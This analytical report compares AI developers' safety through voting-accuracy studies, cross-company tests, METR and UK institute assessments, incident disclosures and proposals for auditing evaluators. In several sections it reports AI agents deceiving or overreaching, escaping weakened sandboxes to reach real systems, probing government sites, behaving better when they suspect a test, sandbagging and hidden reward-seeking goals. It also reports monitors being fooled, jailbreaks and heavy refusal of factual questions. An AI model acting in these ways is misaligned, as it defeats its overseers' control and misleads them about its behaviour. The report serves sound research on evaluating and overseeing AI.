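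Critics dispute that any of this makes the company safe. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that led the effort, set out its objections in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories by November 24.

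The number of signatures is weak evidence about how Anthropic compares with its rivals. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories include Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who belongs to a movement that wants faster technological progress. Others, such as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so their objections presumably differ from Verdon's. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI and now runs a different AI company. One detail of the accusation is also questionable, since Anthropic published its reasons for the February change at length.

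The statement does not contradict the rankings, however, because a company can be the best of nine and still be unsafe. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed it even though his institute's index puts Anthropic first. The index gives Anthropic only a D+ for existential safety, and one reviewer called the company's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

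Anthropic answers the charge of racing by saying it would support a slowdown if others joined. The institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a pause, provided that other leading companies, including those in China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. The institute objects that neither company has said what would trigger or end a pause, and that no company has offered to go first.

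Some critics think Anthropic differs little from its competitors. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September and said that both cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Unlike the index's reviewers, he had seen both companies from the inside, but he is only one person. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that Anthropic has always concentrated too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm current chatbots do. If she is right, rankings built around catastrophic risk will tend to overrate its safety.

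The evidence suggests that Anthropic discloses more than most developers and has made more detailed commitments, but its lead over OpenAI is small, and one of the three rankings puts OpenAI ahead. Anthropic's circumstances have also changed since the institute finished collecting evidence in June. McQue (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* that critics expect the stock-market listing to test whether the company still puts safety ahead of commercial success.

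The charge of racing is also about a company's effect on its rivals, which the rankings barely measure. They assess how carefully each company handles its own models, but a careful company could still make the industry more dangerous if its rapid progress pushed rivals to be less careful. A ranking could include a balancing measure for this, such as how often competitors shortened their safety testing after one of the company's releases.

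## Comparing AI developers by results

To find out whether the practices in these rankings make developers safer, researchers need separate data on how much harm each developer's models cause. Five kinds of outcome matter most.

| Outcome | Public data | Can developers be compared? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to users | Court cases, and tests of whether a model's answers are right | On narrow topics |
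| Misuse | Tests of how long experts take to get past a model's safeguards | Roughly |
| Improper behavior by models, such as deceiving users or exceeding instructions | Developers' own tests, one exchange of tests in 2025, and one outside assessment of four companies | Barely |
| Security breaches | What companies disclose | No |
| Containment failures, in which a model acts outside the environment meant to hold it | What companies disclose | No |

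Tests allow fairer comparisons than records of real events, because an investigator can give every developer's model the same tasks. But a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Records describe real events, but only those that somebody noticed and chose to make public.

### Answers about voting

The clearest recent comparison concerns a modest kind of harm, wrong information about how to vote. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven AI products, with questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated. In 5.9 percent, the error could mislead a voter,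 for example into missing a deadline.

Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four, and OpenAI's ChatGPT in one in ten. If each product answered about the same number of questions, the other four (three from Google, plus Perplexity) had an average error rate of about 7 percent. ChatGPT therefore did much better than Claude but was not exceptional.

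McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's reporting, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that they had checked Claude's answers through that interface against its answers on the web and found them comparable.

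Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since companies often give their consumer products instructions and filters that the developer interface lacks. The testers answered it directly, but with an internal comparison that outsiders cannot easily check.

In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni tested the free models of six developers, with web search turned on, for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). They asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish. The table shows the percentage of answers that were accurate, clear and complete.

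| Model | Developer | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 89 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 84 | 60–64 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 66 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 64 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 63 | 40 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 61 | 38 |

The researchers reached five of the six models, including OpenAI's, through developer interfaces but had to question Meta's by hand, so its results are less comparable. Safeguards missing from those interfaces could have lowered all five scores. For that to explain Claude's 25-point deficit in English, though, Anthropic would have to rely on such safeguards much more than OpenAI did.

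With 150 English questions per model, luck would rarely produce a gap of more than about 10 points, so GPT-5.5's lead over Claude is probably real, but its lead over Gemini may be due to luck. The researchers asked each question only once and reused seven questions in every state, which makes the results somewhat less certain than they would be with 150 unrelated questions.

Claude's 36 percent failure rate in this study and the "one in three" in the October study measure different things. De la Fuente and colleagues also marked an answer down if it left out something a voter needed. Across all six models, 12 percent of English answers were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16 percent were incomplete or unclear. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a third study, by Forum AI, found a factual error in nearly 36 percent of four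 chatbots' answers about elections. When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90 percent of the answers failed. Because the studies count failures differently, it makes sense to compare models' scores only within the same study.

### What the voting tests say about practices

Anthropic reports in its *Election safeguards update* that it gave its own models more than 600 prompts about the midterms before the election. Sonnet 4.6 searched the web 95 percent of the time, which Anthropic took as evidence that users were getting up-to-date information. But when de la Fuente and colleagues tested the same model, also with web search turned on, only 64 percent of its English answers were accurate and complete. Search rate is a process measure, and here a high rate accompanied mediocre results.

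Published policies were no better a guide to results. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published policies for the midterms and that Microsoft had not. Of the two products with the worst results in October, one came from a company with a policy and the other from a company without one.

Among the six developers that de la Fuente and colleagues tested, accuracy in English correlates at about 0.5 with scores in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. With only six companies, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.9, so good practices might go with much better answers or somewhat worse ones. Leaving out Anthropic raises the correlation to 0.87, so an investigator could change the result substantially by choosing which companies to include.

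Anthropic, which ranks first for its practices, therefore did badly on this outcome, but the outcome is narrow. Most of the practices behind its rank address severe risks, and a plan for containing dangerous models is unlikely to improve answers about registration deadlines. Sonnet 4.6 was also the model Anthropic offered without a subscription, not its most capable one. The order changed on another part of the same test, in which the researchers asked leading questions based on false claims about elections. No model endorsed the claims more than 4 percent of the time, but Muse Spark (22 percent) and Gemini (18 percent) gave ambiguous or hedging answers more often than the others, even though Gemini had come second for accuracy.

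### When developers tested each other's models

Comparisons of how models behave under pressure are rarer. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) published results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside its own o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards for the exercise, so the tests assessed the models more than the finished products.

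Neither company came out ahead overall in OpenAI's tests:

- When a user pressed a model to break instructions it had received earlier, the Claude models held out best, slightly ahead of o3.
- Claude was weaker than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. In one scenario the gap disappeared once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.
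- On factual questions without access to the web, the Claude models refused to answer as often as 70 percent of the time. The two OpenAI reasoning models refused less and made up more.
- In tests of scheming, where a model might deceive people in pursuit of a goal, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse, so each company had both a strong model and a weak one.

The results on factual questions show why a balancing measure is necessary. Counting only false statements would favor Claude, while counting only questions answered would favor OpenAI.

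Anthropic's test results were also mixed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, but found worrying behavior in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially in helping with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) adds o4-mini to the models more willing to help with misuse, and says no model seemed seriously misaligned.

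It is reassuring that both companies published results that made a competitor look good, but the way each company built its tests may partly explain those results. OpenAI's staff found many of the prompts in the test of conflicting instructions by probing particular models for weak spots, then replayed the same prompts to other models. A prompt that exploits one model's weakness will often fail on another. OpenAI said it expected Claude to do well because the examples targeted OpenAI's own models. Anthropic's tests may have favored OpenAI's models in the same way. A fairer comparison would have neutral testers spend equal effort attacking each model.

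OpenAI also warned that it was not attempting an exact comparison, and both companies have long since replaced the models involved. The exercise is better evidence that developers can test each other's models than that either company was safer.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. These assessors should learn far more than a competitor could through a public interface. But they can compare OpenAI with other developers only if those developers also let assessors do the same work on similar terms.

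### Safeguards against misuse

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, is better placed to make neutral comparisons. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies.

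A pass-or-fail test would therefore give every developer the same result, so it is more informative to measure how long the testers took. The time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", which works on many kinds of forbidden request, rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours.

That improvement makes developers harder to compare. If safeguards can change that much in one generation, a company may look best only because its model is the newest. An investigator would need to compare models of about the same age, or follow each company through several releases to see whether it stayed ahead.

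Time to jailbreak also measures resistance to skilled testers, but actual misuse depends on who tries to misuse a model and how often. Developers learn about much of that misuse by monitoring their users, so a company that monitors more closely will probably find more.

### METR's assessment of four companies

The broadest assessment of how models behave inside AI companies covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In early 2026, METR gained access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete the work or seem to have completed it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

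METR also concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

METR pooled these findings across the leading developers and did not rank the companies. Its examples came from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests, so a company that shared more could have had more incidents on the list. Ranking the companies by number of incidents would therefore have been unfair.

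Even an unusually thorough test can be hard to use for comparing developers. One METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic and, playing the part of a misbehaving AI, disabled or fooled its monitoring software with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes the way they could read a model's reasoning. The exercise exposed a weakness at Anthropic, but METR's summary describes no equivalent attempt at the other three companies, whose monitors may have been better or worse.

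Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That assessment covered how much AI speeds up research, but details of how a company trains and monitors its models could be just as valuable to competitors. Outsiders may get an evaluator's conclusion about each company without the evidence needed to compare the companies.

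### How much one company's models can differ

Comparing developers is harder still because each has several models, which can behave very differently. In one test, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems, and counted the scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports rates of 39 percent for Mythos 5, 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2.

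Mythos 5 overstepped more than 12 times as often as its successor. If an investigator had ranked developers on this test, Anthropic's place could have depended on which model they picked. It is also unclear how to combine the three figures. Averaging them would give equal weight to a model that millions of people use and one that a few hundred use. Using the worst figure would penalize a company for a bad model even after it had fixed the problem.

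The simplest explanation for the improvement is that Anthropic trained the later models better. Another is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which may lead it to behave better than it would in real work. Mythos 5.2 said it might be in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behavior in actual use harder to predict. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

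Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share s of scenarios, and oversteps at a rate a when it is suspicious and b when it is not. The tester will measure

s × a + (1 − s) × b

If suspicion makes no difference, a and b are equal, and Mythos 5.2 would overstep about 3 percent of the time in real work too. At the other extreme, suppose it is suspicious in 96 percent of scenarios and never oversteps in those. The measured 3.1 percent would then come entirely from the remaining 4 percent of scenarios, and b would be 0.031 / 0.04, or about 78 percent.

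The second case is far-fetched. The 96 percent comes from a different test, and a model can mention that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Opus 5.5 is also some evidence against this explanation, because it had almost the same low rate as Mythos 5.2 even though it was presumably among the recent models that voiced suspicion less often. Better training is therefore probably a large part of the explanation, but we can't tell how large from the measured rate alone.

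Researchers could learn more by comparing scenarios in which a model's output expressed suspicion with those in which it did not, though this would miss any suspicion absent from the output. A comparison of developers could make the company whose models are best at recognizing tests appear to have the best-behaved models. METR was cautious in assessing the four companies, giving little weight to tests of models' tendencies and to staged demonstrations of misalignment.

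### OpenAI's pause and the cost of candor

Records of real incidents avoid this problem, but they depend on disclosure. On September 20, 2026, a research model at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the company's second pause in three months.

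OpenAI disclosed the incident itself on September 25. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that, by OpenAI's account, the company's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received the alert three minutes later. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than its earlier ones, including the July attack on another organization's systems.

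Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the pause came after OpenAI disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. On September 28 the company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI had several real failures in one summer, which is a bad sign, and a count of incidents would make it look like one of the least safe developers. But it also noticed the September incident within minutes, stopped valuable work and told the public. A developer with no monitoring could have had the same failures and looked safer, because it would have had nothing to announce.

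Suppose that two developers publish every incident they detect. One has 20 incidents in a year and detects 90 percent of them, while the other has 60 and detects 10 percent. The first will report 18 incidents and the second 6, so the first will seem three times as dangerous even though it had a third as many incidents. A developer can also seem to get worse as it becomes more careful. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. OpenAI may well find more incidents next year even if its models behave better.

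Anthropic's disclosures are more useful in one respect, because they include the number of chances for something to go wrong. The company reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models had reached real systems outside the test. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Anthropic's July 30 report on the three incidents. According to 北京商报, the two companies affected noticed nothing unusual until Anthropic told them. If Anthropic had not disclosed the incidents, its public record could have shown none of them.

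Anthropic's three incidents in 141,000 runs work out to about one in 47,000, but three incidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A competitor with the same number of runs would need at least 12 incidents before the difference was statistically significant. A competitor that reviewed only 1,000 runs and found no incidents could, by the 3/n rule, still have a rate more than 100 times Anthropic's.

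The rate is also an average over runs with very different chances of an incident. All three incidents happened in tests with outside partners, where setup errors had left the test environment poorly isolated. It may be better to divide by the number of runs under those conditions, which could be far below 141,000. Another developer might have a lower rate just because its partners made fewer mistakes, or a higher rate because it ran harder tests.

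Definitions can change the count even more. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Nobody could compare a company that reported tens of thousands of incidents with one that reported three without knowing what each had counted. As long as companies choose what to count and what to publish, incident records are useful for learning how failures happen but a poor way to find the safest developer.

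### Users, capability and open weights

Even complete and honest records would need adjusting for differences in developers' circumstances, most obviously the number of users. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, which draws on a commercial panel of real conversations, estimates that 70 to 85 percent of people asking chatbots about the two main parties or the midterms used ChatGPT.

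Suppose ChatGPT receives 80 of every 100 questions about voting and Claude receives 2. At the October error rates, ChatGPT would give 8 wrong answers and Claude fewer than 1. ChatGPT would mislead about 12 times as many people, although its error rate is less than a third of Claude's. A government may care most about total harm, but harm per use is the better guide to which developer is doing something worth copying. The number of lawsuits also depends on usage, since a company with a billion users will face more of them than an equally careful company with a million.

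Even harm per use depends on what people ask. Anthropic told NPR that in one week of September, Americans asked Claude who or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent of their conversations. A developer whose customers mostly write software will have fewer chances to mislead voters and more chances to damage a computer system.

Model capability is harder to adjust for because it can make a developer's results better or worse. A more capable model will usually give more accurate answers, so a developer can improve its score on a voting test without taking more care. But a more capable agent can do more damage when it oversteps. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, a useful quality that the company had to balance against unauthorized behavior. METR expects larger and more durable rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible as capabilities advance.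 A company with a weak model may have no containment failures because the model isn't capable of escaping.

Incident counts are also less reliable for developers that release their model weights. Anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it on their own computer, and the developer will have no record of how it is used. The developer may therefore count few incidents because it cannot see most of them. Testing the version on the developer's website would not solve this, because the people most intent on misuse could use an altered copy.

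In a study of hospitals, researchers would adjust statistically for such differences. Nine AI developers provide too little data for many adjustments. Adjusting for number of users, capability and open weights would raise the threshold for a statistically significant correlation between a practice and safety from 0.67 to 0.81.

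## AI evaluators as outliers

Developers that don't search for problems tend to look safer in incident records than they are, so much of the best evidence about developers comes from outsiders who test their models or check their claims. These evaluators probably differ in quality too. If a few reliably catch problems that the others miss, it would be worth finding out how. An evaluator could be unusually good in several ways, none of them easy to measure.

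| What a good evaluator does | Possible measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Finds real problems before release | Share of a model's serious faults it finds | Nobody knows how many faults a real model has |
| Gets results that others can reproduce | Agreement with a second evaluator that has the same access | Both may have the same blind spot |
| Predicts how models will behave in use | Accuracy of forecasts it published beforehand | Some models are easier to predict |
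| Corrects its errors promptly | Time from discovering an error to publishing it | An evaluator that never checks its work has nothing to correct |
| Stays independent of the developer | Who pays, and who controls publication | A developer that pays nothing still controls access |
| Affects decisions | Releases delayed or safeguards added after its findings | The developer may have planned the change anyway |

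### Counting problems

The simplest score for an evaluator, the number of faults it finds, depends on which models it gets to test. Suppose one evaluator tests ten models with two serious faults each and finds 80 percent of the faults. It will report 16 and miss 4. Another tests ten models with ten serious faults each and finds only 30 percent. It will report 30 and miss 70, but its score will be nearly twice as high.

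The detection rate is a better measure, and there is a way to estimate it if two evaluators test the same model separately. If one finds *a* faults, the other finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, then

total faults ≈ (a × b) / m

Suppose one evaluator finds 12 faults in a model and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The first evaluator found 6 of the second's 10, so it probably finds about 60 percent of all faults. If its 12 faults are 60 percent of the total, the model has about 20. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations they can't count in full.

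The method assumes that one evaluator is no more likely to find a fault because the other found it. In practice, both will find the obvious faults, so their findings will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low. Evaluators also rarely test the same version of a model in the same way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare and that repeating a test may require the model's weights.

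### Four evaluators and their independence

METR, whose pooled assessment of four companies could not be used to rank them, is a nonprofit funded by donations. It accepts no money from AI companies or employees of frontier developers, though it uses a lot of free computing credit from the companies it assesses. It seems to have enough money, since METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026. METR also prototyped the approach behind many developers' safety frameworks, so it sometimes judges companies against a kind of policy it helped invent.

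The British government runs and funds the AI Security Institute, so developers have no financial leverage over it. But developers mostly give it access to unreleased models voluntarily, and the government also signs partnerships with AI companies in the hope of investment. The institute is one of METR's donors, which makes agreement between the two slightly less convincing than agreement between unconnected evaluators.

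In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents running on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, the center could run this test without permission, and anyone with enough computing power could repeat it. The center was independent of DeepSeek, but it had an interest in the result because it belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also promotes American technology.

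Apollo Research, based in London, specializes in testing whether models scheme. In 2025 it worked with OpenAI on training models not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in their tests. The collaboration let Apollo read model reasoning that OpenAI hides from the public, but it also meant Apollo was assessing the results of a project it had helped run.

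All four depend on developers for access to unreleased models. An evaluator may find more simply because a company let it see more, which makes it hard to say which is best. Repeating one exercise at several companies would help, and METR has started to do this. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring software. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

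### METR at Anthropic

METR's most revealing work so far examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models improve faster, the company has less time to understand each one before the next arrives. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and use of AI. Most of its members concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

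The access exposed a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. Its public August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. In that version, Anthropic said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but few readers would have guessed from it how close the estimate was to two.

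METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had been harsher about the previous report. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. METR probably would not have written this if it had feared losing access.

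It is less clear whether METR changed what Anthropic did. Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing suggests some influence, but Anthropic said it had based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and it had METR's evidence all along.

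### What the redactions hide

Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on a composite of many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that includes other developers' models gives 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3.

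The team also relied heavily on the evidence that Anthropic redacted. According to METR, much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another team of experts might have reached a different conclusion. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers where the gaps are. Brinsa quotes METR as admitting that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

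Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company said the redacted details could help competitors go faster. This is a stronger reason than most appeals to commercial secrecy, because what competitors might learn is itself dangerous. But it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a second evaluator under the same confidentiality terms, whose review would be the best available test of whether METR read the evidence correctly.

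Redactions would be a bad way to compare evaluators. METR reports them for each assessment, and the assessments with the fewest were not the most open:

- For its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the redactions, which included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, had no effect on the conclusions.
- In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, there were no important redactions except where METR noted them.
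- In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, stated that Anthropic had redacted nothing. But they had seen only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

The November assessment was heavily redacted, although Anthropic had no veto over it, and METR had seen far more than the assessment showed. An evaluator that looks deeper will find more that a company wants to hide.

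The newer terms still leave Anthropic a good deal of control. EconoTimes reports that the company can require redactions only within categories set in advance, but decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator needs, among other things, to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company. METR holds none, but it works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's equipment, and would have no assessment to publish if the company withdrew its permission.

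### METR's forecasts

Published forecasts are another way to judge evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a member of its technical staff, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If METR's later estimate is right, his forecast was much too low, but that error also makes it less likely that METR simply found what it expected to find at Anthropic.

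One forecast is too little to judge anyone by. With many, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

(p − x)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave an event, and x is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. An evaluator that gives a 90 percent chance that users will get past a model's safeguards within a month scores 0.01 if they do and 0.81 if they don't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent earns 0.25. To compare evaluators fairly, someone would have to ask them the same questions about the same models.

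### The UK institute's setup error

On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practicing attacks. Both OpenAI models broke into this one without help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed it. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network.

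The institute also disclosed that a mistake in the test setup gave the models more access at the start than it had intended. The error probably made the task easier, though only new runs without it could show by how much. If GPT-5.6 Sol did not have the same extra access, some of the apparent progress between models would come from the error. The institute still thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and readers who know about the error can decide how far to discount that conclusion.

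Researchers could measure how readily an evaluator discloses its errors. They could collect every known error in its published work, calculate what share the evaluator reported itself, and record how long it took to report them and whether it repeated the tests. Simply counting errors would make evaluators that disclose more of them look worse, just as counting incidents makes more open developers look worse.

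METR has made similar disclosures about its own security. On August 31, METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models in March and used up a lot of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to get internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. It published this about five months after the theft, which looks slow, but it investigated first and disclosed the incidents voluntarily.

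### Testing the testers

Medical laboratories face the same problem as AI evaluators, since nobody knows the right answer for a real patient's sample. They solve this with proficiency testing, in which an organizer sends them samples whose contents it already knows and scores their answers.

In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control, *Crisis in Drug Testing*, Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985) had methadone clinics send prepared urine samples to 13 laboratories as if they came from patients. The worst laboratory missed barbiturates in 94 percent of the samples that contained them, and the best missed 11 percent. For cocaine, miss rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. False alarm rates for methadone ranged from 0 to 66 percent of the samples without it. Both rates are necessary, because a laboratory that reported drugs in every sample would miss nothing.

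The researchers also concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests, just as AI models behave better when they recognize an evaluation. An organizer that wants to know how evaluators normally perform should therefore disguise its samples.

For AI, the equivalent of a prepared sample is a model with a planted fault. Anthropic tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model with a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find the fault. The three teams that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth, which failed, could use the model only through an ordinary interface. Because the exercise involved only one model and four teams, it is better evidence for the value of access than for the skill of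 any team.

The AI Security Institute and its collaborators ran a harder version in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One group prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions, and another group tried but could not reliably identify those models. Because the other models did not deliberately underperform, the exercise could reveal false alarms as well as misses.

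Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than faults that arise by accident in training, so a high score would not guarantee success on real models. Neither exercise compared established evaluators under equal conditions. To make that comparison, somebody would have to prepare many more models, keep the answers secret, and persuade evaluators to risk an embarrassing result.

### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

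In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed turning today's varied arrangements into a system of audits. Auditors would verify each developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and withdraw a conclusion once the facts behind it had changed.

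The proposal defines four "AI Assurance Levels" based on how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At level 2, they see more private information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out deception by the company about anything important. Brundage and colleagues want level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers.

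METR's November assessment seems close to level 2 in access, but its scope was much narrower because it addressed one question about one company. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it still relied on Anthropic's data being complete.

Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors' independence by requiring them to disclose financial ties, imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditing and industry, and standardizing contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the American body that oversees the accountants of public companies. Nobody inspects AI evaluators the way INPO's visiting teams inspect nuclear plants. The need for such oversight will grow once laws require audits, because a company that must hire an auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient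 one.

People from METR, Apollo and several other evaluators helped write the proposal, and their organizations could gain work from it. That is a reason to have someone else score the auditors, but not to dismiss the idea.

A more basic objection to studying evaluators as outliers is that there are too few of them. With four evaluators, the correlation between a practice and quality would have to be at least 0.95 to be statistically significant. If the industry grew to 20 evaluators, the threshold would still be 0.44, and the new evaluators might differ from the old ones in many ways at once.

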